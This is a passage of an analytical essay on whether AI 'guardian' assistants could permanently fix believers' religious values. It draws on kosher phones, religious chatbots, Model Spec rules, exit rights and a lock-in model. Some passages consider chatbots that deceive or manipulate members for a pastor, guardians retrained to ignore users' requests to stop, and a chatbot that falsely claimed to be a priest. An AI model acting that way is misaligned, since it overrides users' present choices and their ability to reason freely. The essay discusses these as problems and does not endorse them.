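Religious chatbots are much newer, and most came from companies and enthusiasts who saw a demand. Quartz reports that Hallow, a Catholic prayer app with more than 23 million downloads, includes an assistant called Magisterium that bases its answers on Church teaching. The same article describes Text with Jesus, which has drawn hundreds of thousands of users, and a service that charges $1.99 a minute for video calls with an AI Jesus.

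Muslims and Jews have similar tools. In 2019, the Dubai government's religious affairs department introduced a chatbot for questions about prayer. Ansari, which the software engineer Waleed Kadous launched in 2023, searches the Qur'an and reports of Muhammad's sayings before it answers. In 2025, people from Chabad, a Hasidic Jewish movement known for its outreach, suggested a chatbot to the computer scientist Moshe Koppel. The result, Rav Dicta, draws on rabbinic literature. NEWSru.co.il reports that Koppel intends it mainly for study and doesn't want it to replace a rabbi.

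Gloo, an American company that serves tens of thousands of churches, comes nearest to building a guardian. When a church signs up, Gloo's system can read the statement of faith on the church's website and make the chatbot answer accordingly, so a pastor can set the doctrine for a whole congregation without any member having to ask. But Five4Faith's *The Ghost(writer) in the Machine* points out that Gloo also lets individuals personalise the chatbot so that its answers reflect what they already believe. These features conflict when a member starts to doubt, because the church's setting would steer her back towards the statement of faith while the personal setting would adapt to her changing beliefs. Companies that depend on satisfied users have a reason to prefer the personal setting.

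Keeping a chatbot orthodox is also difficult. In 2024, the ministry Catholic Answers released "Father Justin", a chatbot that claimed to be a real priest who could hear confessions and said that parents could baptise a baby in Gatorade in an emergency. The ministry demoted it to a lay theologian called Justin. Russell Moore, an evangelical writer, took the episode as a sign of how hard the problem will be for everyone. AI has improved a lot since then, so mistakes this crude are probably less likely now. The ministry also learned of them quickly because the chatbot was public and Catholics complained. A believer alone with her assistant might not recognise a subtler mistake.

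The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, published a benchmark of "theological reliability" in AI models in 2025, and the Chinese model DeepSeek scored highest. Gloo built its own Christian model on DeepSeek, according to Quartz. Its customers therefore get their doctrine from a thin layer on top of a model that a foreign company made for other purposes and could change. Scoring a model's answers to set questions also can't show whether someone who talks to it for ten years will still be a Christian.

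Churches are copying one another's use of AI. Five4Faith cites a survey in which 61% of pastors used AI at least weekly in 2025, up from 43% a year before, though mostly for tasks such as preparing sermons. Justin Lester, a Baptist pastor in California, built an AI "twin" from almost two million words of his sermons, books and messages, and now helps other pastors do the same. The Federalist's *If You’re Using AI To Replace Christian Discipleship, You’re A Bad Pastor* repeats a story about a young woman who shook Lester's hand after church, walked to her car and started chatting with his twin.

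Lester wanted to be available to more people than he had time for. His AI twin is also a rough version of the stored mind that Finnveden and colleagues thought could keep an institution's values fixed. If a congregation kept consulting it after he retired, it would go on giving advice based on his 2026 views, even if he had since changed his mind and had never planned for this to happen.

Others can hardly tell whether someone uses a religious chatbot, so people have little to compete over, and users can leave by closing the app. Chatbots have spread quickly anyway, which suggests that imitation and convenience are enough for light use. It is unclear whether they would be enough to get people to use a tool that restricts them.

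### How far ahead anyone was looking

| | Kosher phones and filters | Accountability software | Religious chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Senior rabbis | A Christian entrepreneur | Companies, ministries and individual enthusiasts |
| How it mainly spread | Orders from leaders, then pressure from schools and neighbours | Recommendations from pastors | Marketing and imitation |
| Whether others can check | Yes, but second phones are easy to hide | Only the chosen ally | Hardly at all |
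| What leaving involves | A new number, and perhaps losing a school place | The ally finds out | Closing the app |
| Main concern | Children and the community's character | The user's own habits | Answers to today's questions |

The rabbis behind the kosher phone studied the technology for months, pressured companies through advertising and had a lawyer draw up a binding contract. They were responding to harm they could already see, especially among the young. At the 2012 rally, Rabbi Ephraim Wachsman said the gathering would determine what Judaism looked like "a few years from now". This was ordinary planning by leaders, and it did not require a view about superintelligence or the next thousand years.

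Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel who now chairs Gloo, may be an exception. He told The Guardian that he hoped to build technology that would improve everyone's life and "hasten the coming of Christ's return." He is thinking about the ultimate future, but this isn't a plan to keep a creed unchanged for billions of years, and churches can buy Gloo's products without sharing his hope.

The three cases therefore support the spread view's claim that nobody has to be strategic about the singularity. They give less support to the idea that such a practice spreads by itself. The only practice that reached nearly everyone in a community had a central committee, a visible mark and schools that could turn children away. Few churches have that much power over their members, who can usually find another school, another congregation or a spouse from outside.

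Phones and apps are also limited as evidence about guardians. A kosher phone blocks one source of outside ideas, and Covenant Eyes reports on one kind of behaviour. Religious chatbots discuss belief, but only when asked. None of them steers what a person believes over a lifetime. The figures count devices and users, and don't show how many people would have left their faith without these products.

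A capable AI guardian might succeed where these tools fail. It could infer from gaps in its user's day that she has a second phone, or respond to the loneliness that led her to use it. But it would be more intrusive than anything believers have accepted so far, and the second phone would have an equally capable AI on it.

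## Who would opt in, and who would be allowed to

Billions of people, including most believers, keep the religion they grew up with. But people can stay in a religion all their lives without wanting anything to hold them there, so the number who would opt in to a guardian AI might be smaller.

### How many people stay

Pew Research Center's *Globally, 1 in 10 adults under 55 have left their childhood religion* reports that 91% of adults under 55 across 117 countries and territories still have the religion they grew up in, or still have none if they were raised without one. The share is 99% for Muslims and Hindus, 83% for Christians and 78% for Buddhists. Pew's *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions* reports that 50% of South Korean adults and 28% of Americans no longer identify with their childhood religion, compared with 5% or less in India, Israel, Nigeria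 and Thailand. These figures count a Catholic who becomes a Baptist as having stayed. A broader count in Hinduism Today's *Why do some people stay in their religion and others leave* (2025) puts switching among Americans at 35%.

The figures are based on what people tell interviewers and don't show why anyone stayed. Algeria, Brunei, Egypt and Malaysia have laws that penalise leaving Islam for another religion. An Egyptian who has privately lost his faith has good reason to keep calling himself a Muslim.

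High retention could mean low demand. Someone in a village where nobody leaves the faith has no reason to ask an AI to keep him in it, but a Korean Presbyterian whose siblings have all stopped going to church might consider it. Pew also found that switching is more common in richer, better-educated countries, with a median of 18% in the most developed places and 3% in the least. So the people with the most reason to want a guardian tend to live where they could afford one. American parents, for example, can't count on the next generation to return to church unaided, since *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (Cooperman, 2026) found no clear evidence that any birth cohort had become more religious in recent years.

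Strict groups that live apart keep most of their children as members. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates the North American Amish population at 421,200 and says at least 85% of Amish children join the church as young adults. The population doubles about every 20 years, with few converts. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that only 154 outsiders had joined in the past 70 or 80 years, while the average Amish woman has 6.1 children.

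Leaving the community has become more common among ultra-Orthodox Israelis. Tercatin reports in *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* that 12.5% of those born between 1997 and 2001 no longer identify as ultra-Orthodox, compared with 8.9% of those born between 1982 and 1986. The younger group, who were still children when rabbis introduced the kosher phone, left more often than people who grew up before it, though even more might have left without it. The share leaving had fallen earlier, from about 13% of those born around 1960 to roughly 7.5% after the community closed itself off in the 1970s.

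Most of those who left hadn't lost their faith. Two-thirds still call themselves religious or traditional-religious, and only 18% are secular. Yehuda Moses began to leave at 25, after his Hasidic group's grand rabbi excommunicated him for criticising a plan to collect money from poor members for a new synagogue. An assistant would have had to talk him out of a grievance against his rabbi, so a good answer to every doubt about God would have been no use to him.

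### People who are certain

Demand might instead come from people who are sure they are right. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win, including violence. It estimates that at least hundreds of millions of people hold fanatical views. Part of the evidence is a survey that asked 1,084 people in six countries whether hell should be created, if it didn't exist, so that evil people would suffer forever. The share who agreed and gave matching answers to two related questions was 11% to 14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. With an average of about 180 respondents per country, each figure could easily be off by five percentage points. Another study, reported by the German science news service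 idw, found that 4% to 9% of the population supported various forms of political violence.

Support for violence is a poor guide to who would want a guardian. The Amish are pacifists, so they fall outside this definition of fanaticism, yet few groups work harder to keep their way of life. Ulysses asked to be tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens would tempt him, but a person who is absolutely certain doesn't expect to change and might find the offer of a guardian insulting.

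*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics resist further reflection and try to lock in their values. They may be more willing to do this to other people than to themselves. For example, a man who is insulted by the offer of an AI to guard his own values might still install one for his daughter.

The best evidence on whether people would agree to be bound is still the modest demand for existing commitment devices. Only a minority of people in Laibson's experiments chose to commit themselves, and Covenant Eyes has reached at most about 1% of American Christian adults.

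### Why believers might refuse

Many traditions teach that faith must be free. The Second Vatican Council declared in 1965 that the act of faith is free by its nature, and a verse of the Qur'an rules out compulsion in religion. A believer could reply that she chose her guardian freely, as a nun chooses her vows. But religions that accept vows usually provide a way out of them. The Catholic Church can release a nun from perpetual vows, a panel of three Jewish men can annul many kinds of vow, and a Muslim who breaks an oath can make up for it by feeding ten poor people. A guardian that never released its user would be stricter than any of these.

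Relying on a machine for faith may also look like idolatry. In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), two Vatican departments warned that AI could be more seductive than the idols of the Bible because it can speak. Calvinists have a different reason to object. They believe that God himself preserves true believers to the end, so a Calvinist who installed a guardian might seem to doubt that he will.

People who opted in would also have to choose which version of their faith to fix. Suppose a Catholic had told her assistant in 2017 to keep her faithful to the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching. In 2018 Pope Francis changed the text to call the death penalty inadmissible. Her assistant would have had to decide whether to keep to the text she had in mind or accept the revision because she meant to follow the Church. Other parishioners would have worded their instructions differently,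 and some would have wanted the Catechism of 1566. If each of them locked in a different version, they could never again settle an argument by persuasion.

Leaders have their own reasons to keep doctrine open to change. In the 1880s the American government was prosecuting Latter-day Saints for polygamy, and Congress dissolved the church as a legal body and moved to take its property. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced that he would obey the law and advised members to do the same. Some refused, and their successors still practise polygamy in breakaway groups. If guardians had held members to the teaching of 1880, Woodruff might have lost either his church or most of its members. In 1978 a later president, Spencer Kimball, announced a revelation that opened the priesthood to black men, whom the church had excluded for more than a century. The church was about to open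 a temple in Brazil, where many members had mixed ancestry.

A leader who remembered this history would probably prefer assistants that kept members loyal to the leadership. The creed could then keep changing, so the foresight view would be right about drift, but the leaders would choose its direction.

### Whether a few strict groups are enough

Defenders of the spread view can accept all these reasons and reply that most believers could refuse without stopping lock-in. Suppose, hypothetically, that 99% of the world's 6 billion believers want no guardian, and that 99% of the rest insist on being able to switch it off. That leaves 600,000 people who would bind themselves permanently, more than the total number of Amish.

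But the strictest groups gain the least from a guardian. If the Amish halved their losses from 15% of children to 7.5%, they would keep only 9% more of them, and their large families already give them far more growth than that. They are also wary of new technology, like the ultra-Orthodox leaders who have restricted AI. A community that loses half its children would keep 50% more of them by halving its losses. Such a community has a strong reason to try a guardian but little power to make anyone use one, and if it tightens its rules, it may lose members faster.

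The AI safety researcher who predicted that isolation would become easy expects demand from much more ordinary believers, reasoning that most people would put a core belief ahead of reflection. Experiments in which people preferred agreeable chatbots also suggest demand, but they measured only what people wanted from a current conversation. A third of Americans have left the faith of their childhood, and some of them would presumably have asked for a guardian at 18 and regretted it at 40 if they couldn't cancel it. The researcher's claim is therefore stronger for standing instructions than for irrevocable ones.

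### People who don't choose

Children may be the largest group of users. Parents already have wide power over what their children learn. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14, because high school threatened their way of life. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children, who might want something different. A sceptic doubted that society would let AI shelter people so thoroughly, and the researcher cited American homeschooling as the obvious precedent. Homeschooling didn't surprise the sceptic, who still doubted that anything like it would become common enough to split society.

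The age at which parents' control ends matters a great deal because most people who leave ultra-Orthodox life do so between 17 and 25, according to Tercatin. A guardian that parents controlled until their child turned 18 would stop just as the child became likely to leave, though its effects could last longer. Moses, now 52, grew up believing that prayer alone could cure illness and knew nothing about how the body works. Among men who have left, 58% have low-skilled jobs, compared with 33% of ultra-Orthodox men and 35% of other Jewish men.

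An AI tutor could make it harder or easier for children who leave a religious community to earn a living. Parents who wanted obedient children could have it teach them nothing useful outside the community. If parents wanted their children to prosper, the tutor could teach mathematics and English to a high standard but leave out whatever threatened the faith, which would make it much easier for those children to support themselves if they ever left.

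Adults may not get a choice either. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Restricting what a chatbot may say is much less than ordering it to keep each user loyal. But once hundreds of millions of people ask one assistant about history, work and marriage, a government that controls its answers has much of what it would need to keep them loyal. States that punish people for leaving Islam could similarly require a guardian AI on every phone.

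In such a country, the number of people willing to opt in would hardly matter. The argument that few believers are both orthodox and strategic would have to apply to rulers, and a handful of rulers could bind a billion people. They would also need a reason to make the official creed permanent. Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, his successors had dropped much of his economic policy. A system that held every citizen and official to the Maoism of 1975 would have obstructed those changes, so, like Woodruff, they would have benefited more from loyalty to whoever was in charge.

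### What AI companies would permit

Companies that sell AI assistants also decide which requests their assistants will carry out. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 version, which is reorganised around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, and another is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build products on its models give directions within them, and users direct the work within whatever limits remain.

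OpenAI is reluctant to refuse a request just because it disapproves of the user's beliefs. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's idea of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". So a believer who asks for help staying Catholic should get it.

She would have more trouble making the request permanent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage on what a model should do when someone's immediate wish may not be what they would want after thinking. The model may point out overlooked consequences, or remind a user that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments". It should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. On a bad night, the assistant could remind the woman how much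 her faith has meant to her. If she still told it to stop, it would have to stop, because an old instruction can't replace her present decision any more than a forecast can.

A church could get around this by building its own app, because developers rank above users. It could tell the model to keep defending the creed whatever a member said, just as a bank can stop customers from using its chatbot to write poems. The member could delete the app, but she couldn't override the church's instruction while using it. The church would still be bound by the "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which rule out severe harms such as violence, along with using the models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left these unchanged. It is unclear whether a pastor's app for 500 willing members would count as manipulation.

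Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's character and judgement and less on rules. Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make their own decisions and protect their ability to reason for themselves. People may depend on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Claude should almost never deceive anyone, and it should not let the business that deploys it turn it against its users. The constitution also lets Claude answer questions from within a religion without vouching for the religion. Neither company discusses a request to be kept faithful, so the entries below are inferences.

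| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| "When I doubt, give me my Church's best answer" | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Don't show me criticism of my Church" | Probably allowed until she asks to see it | The same, with more concern about dependence |
| "Ignore me if I ever tell you to stop" | The later instruction wins | The later instruction probably wins |
| A pastor's "Keep my members in the Church, and don't let them notice" | The pastor may restrict topics but not manipulate members | The pastor may restrict topics but not deceive or manipulate members |

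Anthropic may have difficulty with the word "reflection". A woman whose assistant has chosen her reading for ten years will probably endorse the arrangement when she reflects on it, and someone would have to decide whether her endorsement counts.

In 2025, before either document existed in its present form, commenters on the researcher's forecast disagreed about whether such rules would prevent sealed communities. One thought they would, because the rules arguably required models to be objective, and expected that to change only through a power struggle inside a company. Another read OpenAI's rules as letting religious parents teach their children that the Earth is a few thousand years old, and letting community leaders who wrote the app's instructions keep unwelcome information from members. The October 2026 revision seems closer to the second reading for willing adults. It protects children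 and unwilling members somewhat more, because a model that should strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves can't easily help hide their options from them.

### Whether an honest chatbot would reach everyone

A commenter in the same discussion argued that sealed communities would leak regardless of the companies' rules, but was not very confident in the argument and presented it as speculation.

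1. Nobody will be able to sell a chatbot that prevents its user from ever talking to an honest one.
2. So most people will sooner or later talk to an honest chatbot that cares about them, out of curiosity or by accident.
3. If that chatbot thinks they are in a bad situation, it will eventually talk them out of their beliefs, perhaps by first persuading them to keep in touch.

The researcher replied that if people knew one chatbot would make them lose their faith and another wouldn't, they would choose the second, and that somebody would sell it. The researcher also doubted that honest chatbots were a special case, because a filter that people installed against AI swindlers would keep out an honest atheist too. The commenter agreed that a lot depended on how much filtering people could legally do.

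The third step looks weakest because it depends on an honest, caring chatbot seeing a contented believer as someone to rescue. Under OpenAI's rules, it should help her think and leave the decision to her, and none of the 20 models that Israelsen and colleagues tested campaigned for a change of faith. Malki, the young woman who left her Hasidic community with an AI's help, already wanted to leave. An honest chatbot might greatly help people like her but make little difference to the woman who likes her parish.

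The second step is more plausible, but "sooner or later" could mean a long time. Suppose a believer has a one-in-ten chance each year of a serious conversation with an outside AI, and one such conversation in a hundred leads her to give up her faith. Her risk is then 0.1% a year, as low as the risk from the rarer accidents that could end an instruction. The risk the commenter describes is therefore small for a guardian over an ordinary lifetime but serious for one meant to last for centuries.

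### Competition and open models

A company that refuses to build a strict guardian AI may lose customers to one that will. The researcher expected companies to compete on how much their models validated users' beliefs unless regulators stopped them. Some of this competition would work against lock-in, since agreeable chatbots also tend to encourage users who want to leave their group. Parents and pastors, who would often be paying, would look for something firmer.

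Company rules matter even less for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. A church with a competent programmer could retrain one to defend its creed and ignore requests to stop. Gloo has already built a Christian model on DeepSeek's open-weight model, and it did not need DeepSeek to approve the theology.

A church that ran its own copy would also be safe from a company retiring the model or revising its character, a risk that commercial customers can't avoid. But a model frozen in 2028 would by 2040 be defending the congregation against arguments from far more capable systems, and it might not even recognise that some of those arguments were about religion. To keep up, the congregation would have to adopt newer models and risk small changes in the creed with each one.

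### Limits on permanent commitments

In the original exchange, the commenter who held the foresight view suggested a global rule against people making permanent commitments without some awareness of what they were giving up. Informed consent to surgery is a familiar model for such a rule. A believer who wanted an irrevocable guardian might have to learn how often people's convictions change over a lifetime, spend a year without the assistant, and then confirm her request to somebody who had nothing to gain from it.

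This would protect people who hadn't thought about it and teenagers who were showing off, but it would do little about those who fully understood the commitment. A believer who expects eternal life may accept every fact about the opportunities she is giving up and still find them trivial compared with heaven. People might also prepare for a required test with the same assistant that was steering them towards the commitment.

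In an earlier discussion with Dai about how people might make bad decisions about their own values, an alignment researcher proposed a stronger measure, "paternalistic" restrictions on some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible. The researcher counted the power to lock in a poor view among the greatest worries about AI after alignment itself. The researcher thought totalitarian governments were only a small part of the danger, and that free citizens of a worldwide democracy might do just as badly.

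Such a restriction would keep people from making some commitments even if they understood them. The simplest version would require an assistant to obey its user's latest instruction to stop, whatever she had said before. A second rule could forbid the assistant to tell anyone that she had told it to stop, which would also remove much of the social pressure. Neither rule would affect a believer who is content with her guardian and never tells it to stop.

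The law has some experience with letting people bind their future selves. In 1996 Missouri began to let problem gamblers ban themselves from its casinos for life. In 2012 it changed the rules so that they could apply to have the ban lifted after five years. Gamblers can still protect themselves from lapses in self-control, but they no longer have to make a decision for the rest of their lives.

The third proposal is exit rights, which would let a group live as it liked provided that anyone could leave. John Stuart Mill defended a version of this in *On Liberty* (1859), with the Latter-day Saints as his example. He strongly disapproved of polygamy but thought outsiders should not suppress it in Utah, so long as the Saints attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave.

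A right to leave is of little use to people who have nowhere to go. Out for Change, the organisation whose study Tercatin describes, helps about 1,500 former ultra-Orthodox Israelis a year, and its head of research says many have neither money from their families nor the skills to get a job. Only 54% of those who have left are satisfied with their finances, compared with 73% of those who stayed. To be useful, a right to leave would have to include a decent education, some money and a telephone that can reach people outside. In a colony orbiting another star, it would also have to include a ship, or another colony nearby willing to take people in.

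Exit rights help people who want to leave, so they work well against pressure from neighbours but poorly against a guardian that removes the wish to leave. Restrictions on commitments have a similar weakness. Of the three proposals, a year without the assistant comes closest to helping someone whose doubts the assistant has been answering before she noticed them.

### Whether such limits are illiberal

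The researcher who predicted that isolation would become easy thought it would be illiberal to make every AI follow an official policy on how its users should reflect and change their minds. Company employees have no obvious authority to decide how much of the outside world a Hasidic family must see. This is a strong objection to compulsory exposure. A government that made believers talk to an honest chatbot every month would be running a religious re-education programme, even if the chatbot was polite.

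This argument is much weaker against a rule that people can always say "stop". Such a rule applies equally to Catholics, communists and atheists, and leaves them all free to keep the same beliefs for life. Courts already refuse to enforce some freely made promises, and no one can sell himself into slavery. Mill thought the ban on selling oneself was consistent with liberty, because the reason to respect a person's choices is to let him keep making them, and a man who sells himself gives up that freedom.

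A believer who wants to be certain of dying a Catholic does lose something, because the rule denies her the only product that could guarantee it. She may reasonably feel that the state has sided with a stranger, her older self, against her. People who share Parfit's sense that the older self may be someone else can answer that the stranger is the one who will have to live with the arrangement. Anyone who thinks she will be the same person has to argue instead that her judgement at sixty deserves at least as much weight as her judgement at twenty.

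Where children are involved, both restricting parents and leaving them in control could be called illiberal. A rule that gave a daughter control of the guardian at 18 would restrict her parents in order to protect her later freedom. Liberals have long disagreed about how much control parents should have over a child's education, and AI doesn't settle that disagreement.

Enforcement might be the most illiberal part of a ban on guardians without an off switch. Officials would have to inspect people's own computers to make sure nobody was running one, and a government able to do that could enforce a creed of its own. A more modest law would cover only companies that sell assistants, schools that require them, and courts that might otherwise uphold the contracts. Under that law, a believer could still bind herself by running her own copy of an open model and having her brother keep the password.

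## How much of the future could be locked in without a plan

Suppose that laws, companies and clergy made irrevocable guardians so unpopular that each year only one in a thousand people without a guardian got one. If nobody ever gave one up, 63% of people would have one after 1,000 years, without anyone having to plan it.

### Easy to enter, hard to leave

Let *L* be the share of people who are locked in, *a* the share of the others who lock in each year, and *b* the share of locked-in people who get out each year. Ignoring births and deaths, *L* changes each year by

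*a*(1 − *L*) − *bL*

*L* stops changing when as many people leave as enter, which happens at *L* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 1%, *L* is then 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. The table keeps *a* at 0.1% and varies *b*. All these rates are invented.

| Share who get out each year | Locked in after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 63% | Everyone |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 61% | 91% |
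| 0.1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 1% | 6.1% | 9% | 9% |

After a century, the first three rows are almost the same, so people living then couldn't tell from the number of guardians whether half of humanity would end up locked in or all of it. They would have to count how many people got out, which at a rate of 0.01% is one person in 10,000.

When exits are rare, the entry rate mainly affects how long the process takes. If one person in 10,000 locks in each year and nobody leaves, it takes 10,000 years for 63% of people to be locked in, which is a short delay in a future of a billion years. The equation doesn't include motives, so foresight matters only if it changes one of the two rates, for instance because somebody has to maintain the guardians to keep the exit rate *b* low.

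In the model, everyone is equally likely to lock in their values. If nine people in ten would in reality never consider it, the share who lock in can't pass 10%, however long the process runs.

The share of people who are locked in can also hold steady while the people themselves change. If 1% get out each year, the average stay is 100 years, so the practice would be common but hardly anyone's values would be fixed for long. For half of those now locked in to remain so after a billion years, *b* would have to be below one in a billion. Accidents might end an ordinary standing instruction at a far higher rate, 0.1% to 1% a year. Slow accumulation therefore supports the spread view only if people adopt much tighter arrangements than "keep me faithful".

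### Deaths, births and large families

Death has always limited how many people are locked into their values. If people live for 80 years on average, about 1.25% die each year. If every newborn starts out free and 0.1% of free people become locked in each year, the locked-in share settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 1.25), or about 7%, even if no one who is locked in ever changes their mind. With average lives of 1,000 years, the share would settle at 50%, and without death, everyone would eventually be locked in.

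Locked-in children can replace locked-in parents who die. Suppose again that lives last 80 years and nobody leaves, but that some children of locked-in parents are locked in too. If 85% of them are, roughly the share of Amish children who join their church, the total locked-in share settles at about 35%. If 98% are, it settles at 80%. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers the extreme case in which each generation passes on its values perfectly. It also suggests that people may become able to edit their own beliefs, so that a religious zealot could choose "unshakeable certainty". That would bring *b* close to zero without any guardian.

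Large families have a similar effect. In the case where 1% of locked-in people get out each year, the locked-in share settles at 9%. If the locked-in population otherwise grew two percentage points a year faster than everyone else, its share would settle at about 54%.

### Which groups remain

Groups that do little to defend their beliefs tend to dissolve into the society around them, so after a few centuries most surviving groups are ones that did defend them. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's argument that cultures whose traits help them entrench themselves come to dominate the world. Cultures can become dominant this way without having a theory of how they survive.

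In *The Insular Fertile Future*, Hanson predicts that if birth rates keep falling, groups with many children will take over, provided they can keep those children from joining the low-fertility culture outside. He expects this to happen long before humanity could die out, which would take about 1,600 years if a population of seven billion halved every two generations. He concedes that many young people now leave such groups. The winners would therefore have to isolate their members better, through "some combination of genes, culture, and tech", and AI guardians could be the tech.

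Hanson has since built a larger theory around this prediction, which *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises after an interview with him. In his view, cultures stay well adapted if there are many of them, the bad ones die out, and they don't change too quickly for reasons unrelated to survival. A few centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and famine and war often destroyed the ones that worked badly. Now a single elite culture dominates, cultures hardly ever die, and activists win admiration by changing norms. Hanson thinks the dominant culture is drifting into habits that can't sustain it. He expects innovation to stop within 50 to 100 years and groups like the Amish to repopulate the Earth over the following centuries. In a 2024 talk quoted in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he said the Amish and Mennonites "will just keep doubling".

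If today's 421,200 Amish keep doubling every 20 years, they will number about 13 million in a century, 431 million in two and 14 billion in three. But a commenter on the same post objects that a lot can happen in 50 to 100 years. Hundreds of millions of Amish could not live in small farming communities, and in cities they would meet the culture they now avoid. *I don't think the Amish are the future of America* attributes such groups' high birth rates to keeping women at home and poorly educated, and that may not last. AI might also keep innovation going while the population shrinks. Hanson accepts this in principle but doubts that cheap human-level AI will arrive in time, which now looks much too pessimistic.

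The idea that fertile believers will take over has already been partly tested. In 2010, the political scientist Eric Kaufmann predicted that fundamentalist groups would keep growing because they had more children and kept most of them. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* finds that most of the groups in his book had fewer children than before and also lost members. Religious families in Europe and the United States have had more children than secular ones for centuries, yet the secular share of the population has grown. St. Marys, a Kansas town popular with traditionalist Catholics, reportedly has more than twice the state's birth rate, but its population fell from 2,664 to 2,652 between 2015 and 2020.

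The clearest exceptions are the Amish and similar groups, and ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel. A commenter on the retrospective cites researchers' estimates that 10 to 15% of young Amish now leave, compared with 18 to 24% in the past. The researchers suggest that people unsuited to Amish life have been leaving the gene pool for generations. Another commenter thinks the outside world may simply have become less attractive.

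The retrospective does find good evidence for a narrower kind of selection. Where unbelief is socially acceptable, moderates often give up religion altogether, so fundamentalists become a larger share of the remaining believers. This can happen even while religion as a whole declines.

Guardians would affect selection most if strict groups began to have small families. Ignoring early deaths and converts, the size of each generation relative to the last is half the number of children per woman times the share of children who stay. At the Amish average of 6.1 children, raising that share from 85% to 95% makes each generation 2.9 times as large as the last instead of 2.6 times. At 2.2 children, the same increase turns a group that shrinks by 6.5% each generation into one that grows by 4.5%.

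But a fixed creed could be a handicap, because selection favours whatever survives and grows. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson expects people to copy digital minds so quickly that the minds' wages fall to subsistence level, and badly adapted cultures would start dying again. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that capitalism will then push AIs towards better-adapted cultures, unless people insist on tying them to human ones. A guardian is tied to a human culture by design, so it can't drop an awkward doctrine even if a rival without that doctrine is doing better.

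A successful creed may also attract opponents. In a talk in December 2025, Beren Millidge pointed out that when one species does very well, others evolve to exploit or resist it, which keeps nature varied despite fierce competition. If half the world shared one locked-in creed, swindlers and missionaries would have a strong reason to study its weak points.

Creeds might therefore need protection from competition to last. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, worried about "locust-like" values devoted only to consuming resources and expanding as fast as possible. Almost any creed that spent part of its wealth on worship could lose to them. Keeping such values out might take an order so strict that it also fixed many other things in place. A creed could survive under that order even if it competed poorly. Hanson doubts that even this would last forever, because he expects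 Earth's civilisation to meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years.

### Whether creeds would still drift

A group with high fertility can have many descendants and still lose its creed. The religious settlers who sailed on the *Mayflower* in 1620 had broken with the Church of England because they thought it beyond reform. By some counts, about a tenth of Americans are descended from them and their fellow Puritans, according to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*. But by the early nineteenth century, the church they founded in Plymouth had become Unitarian and given up the doctrine of the Trinity. This change, in less than two hundred years, fits the foresight view's prediction of drift.

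Keeping a text's words fixed doesn't stop people from reinterpreting them, as happened with usury. The Torah still contains the words "an eye for an eye", but the rabbis of the Talmud ruled that they mean paying compensation.

Rivalry made ultra-Orthodox Judaism stricter, but it can also change a creed in no consistent direction. Dai has suggested that beliefs, like clothes, partly serve to show others what sort of person one is, and so drift as fashions do.

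AI enforcement would remove several causes of past drift. Plymouth's congregation changed as old members died, their children learned the faith imperfectly and new ministers brought new ideas. An AI guardian could teach every child the same lessons and warn against the new minister. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AGI-enforced institutions among the developments that are fairly likely in our lifetimes and could have extremely long-lasting effects. AI will probably also make outside culture change faster, which could persuade more people to shut it out before thinking much about it.

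New situations are harder to remove. A Catholic's guardian might have to decide whether a digital copy of a person can be baptised, or whether both copies of a husband are still married to his wife. The Catechism doesn't cover these cases, so each answer adds something to the creed. Suppose each ruling moves the creed one step in a random direction. After 10,000 rulings, it will typically be about 100 steps from where it started, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. If every step is in the same direction, it will be 10,000 steps away.

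Checking each ruling with the founders' stored minds would prevent most of this build-up, but ordinary families would have no such minds to consult. The historical record of drift is therefore weak evidence about whether a well-guarded person would keep her faith through a very long life, but better evidence about whether a creed guarded by ordinary households would keep its meaning for 2,000 years.

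### Two guesses at the loss

In 2021, Dai discussed the wider problem with Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who favoured "paternalistic" restrictions on some binding commitments. Christiano had proposed separating competition from deliberation. AIs would earn money, fight wars and provide security for people, who could take their time deciding what they really wanted. Dai asked how much of the future's potential value would be lost because people deliberated badly. He counted both people who never "snap out of" a bad idea and people who are talked into one and then ask their AIs to lock it in.

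Dai thought the loss could easily be more than 50%. Christiano guessed 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. Competition might halve the easy failures by punishing people who made them, but it would do little about most of the hard ones.

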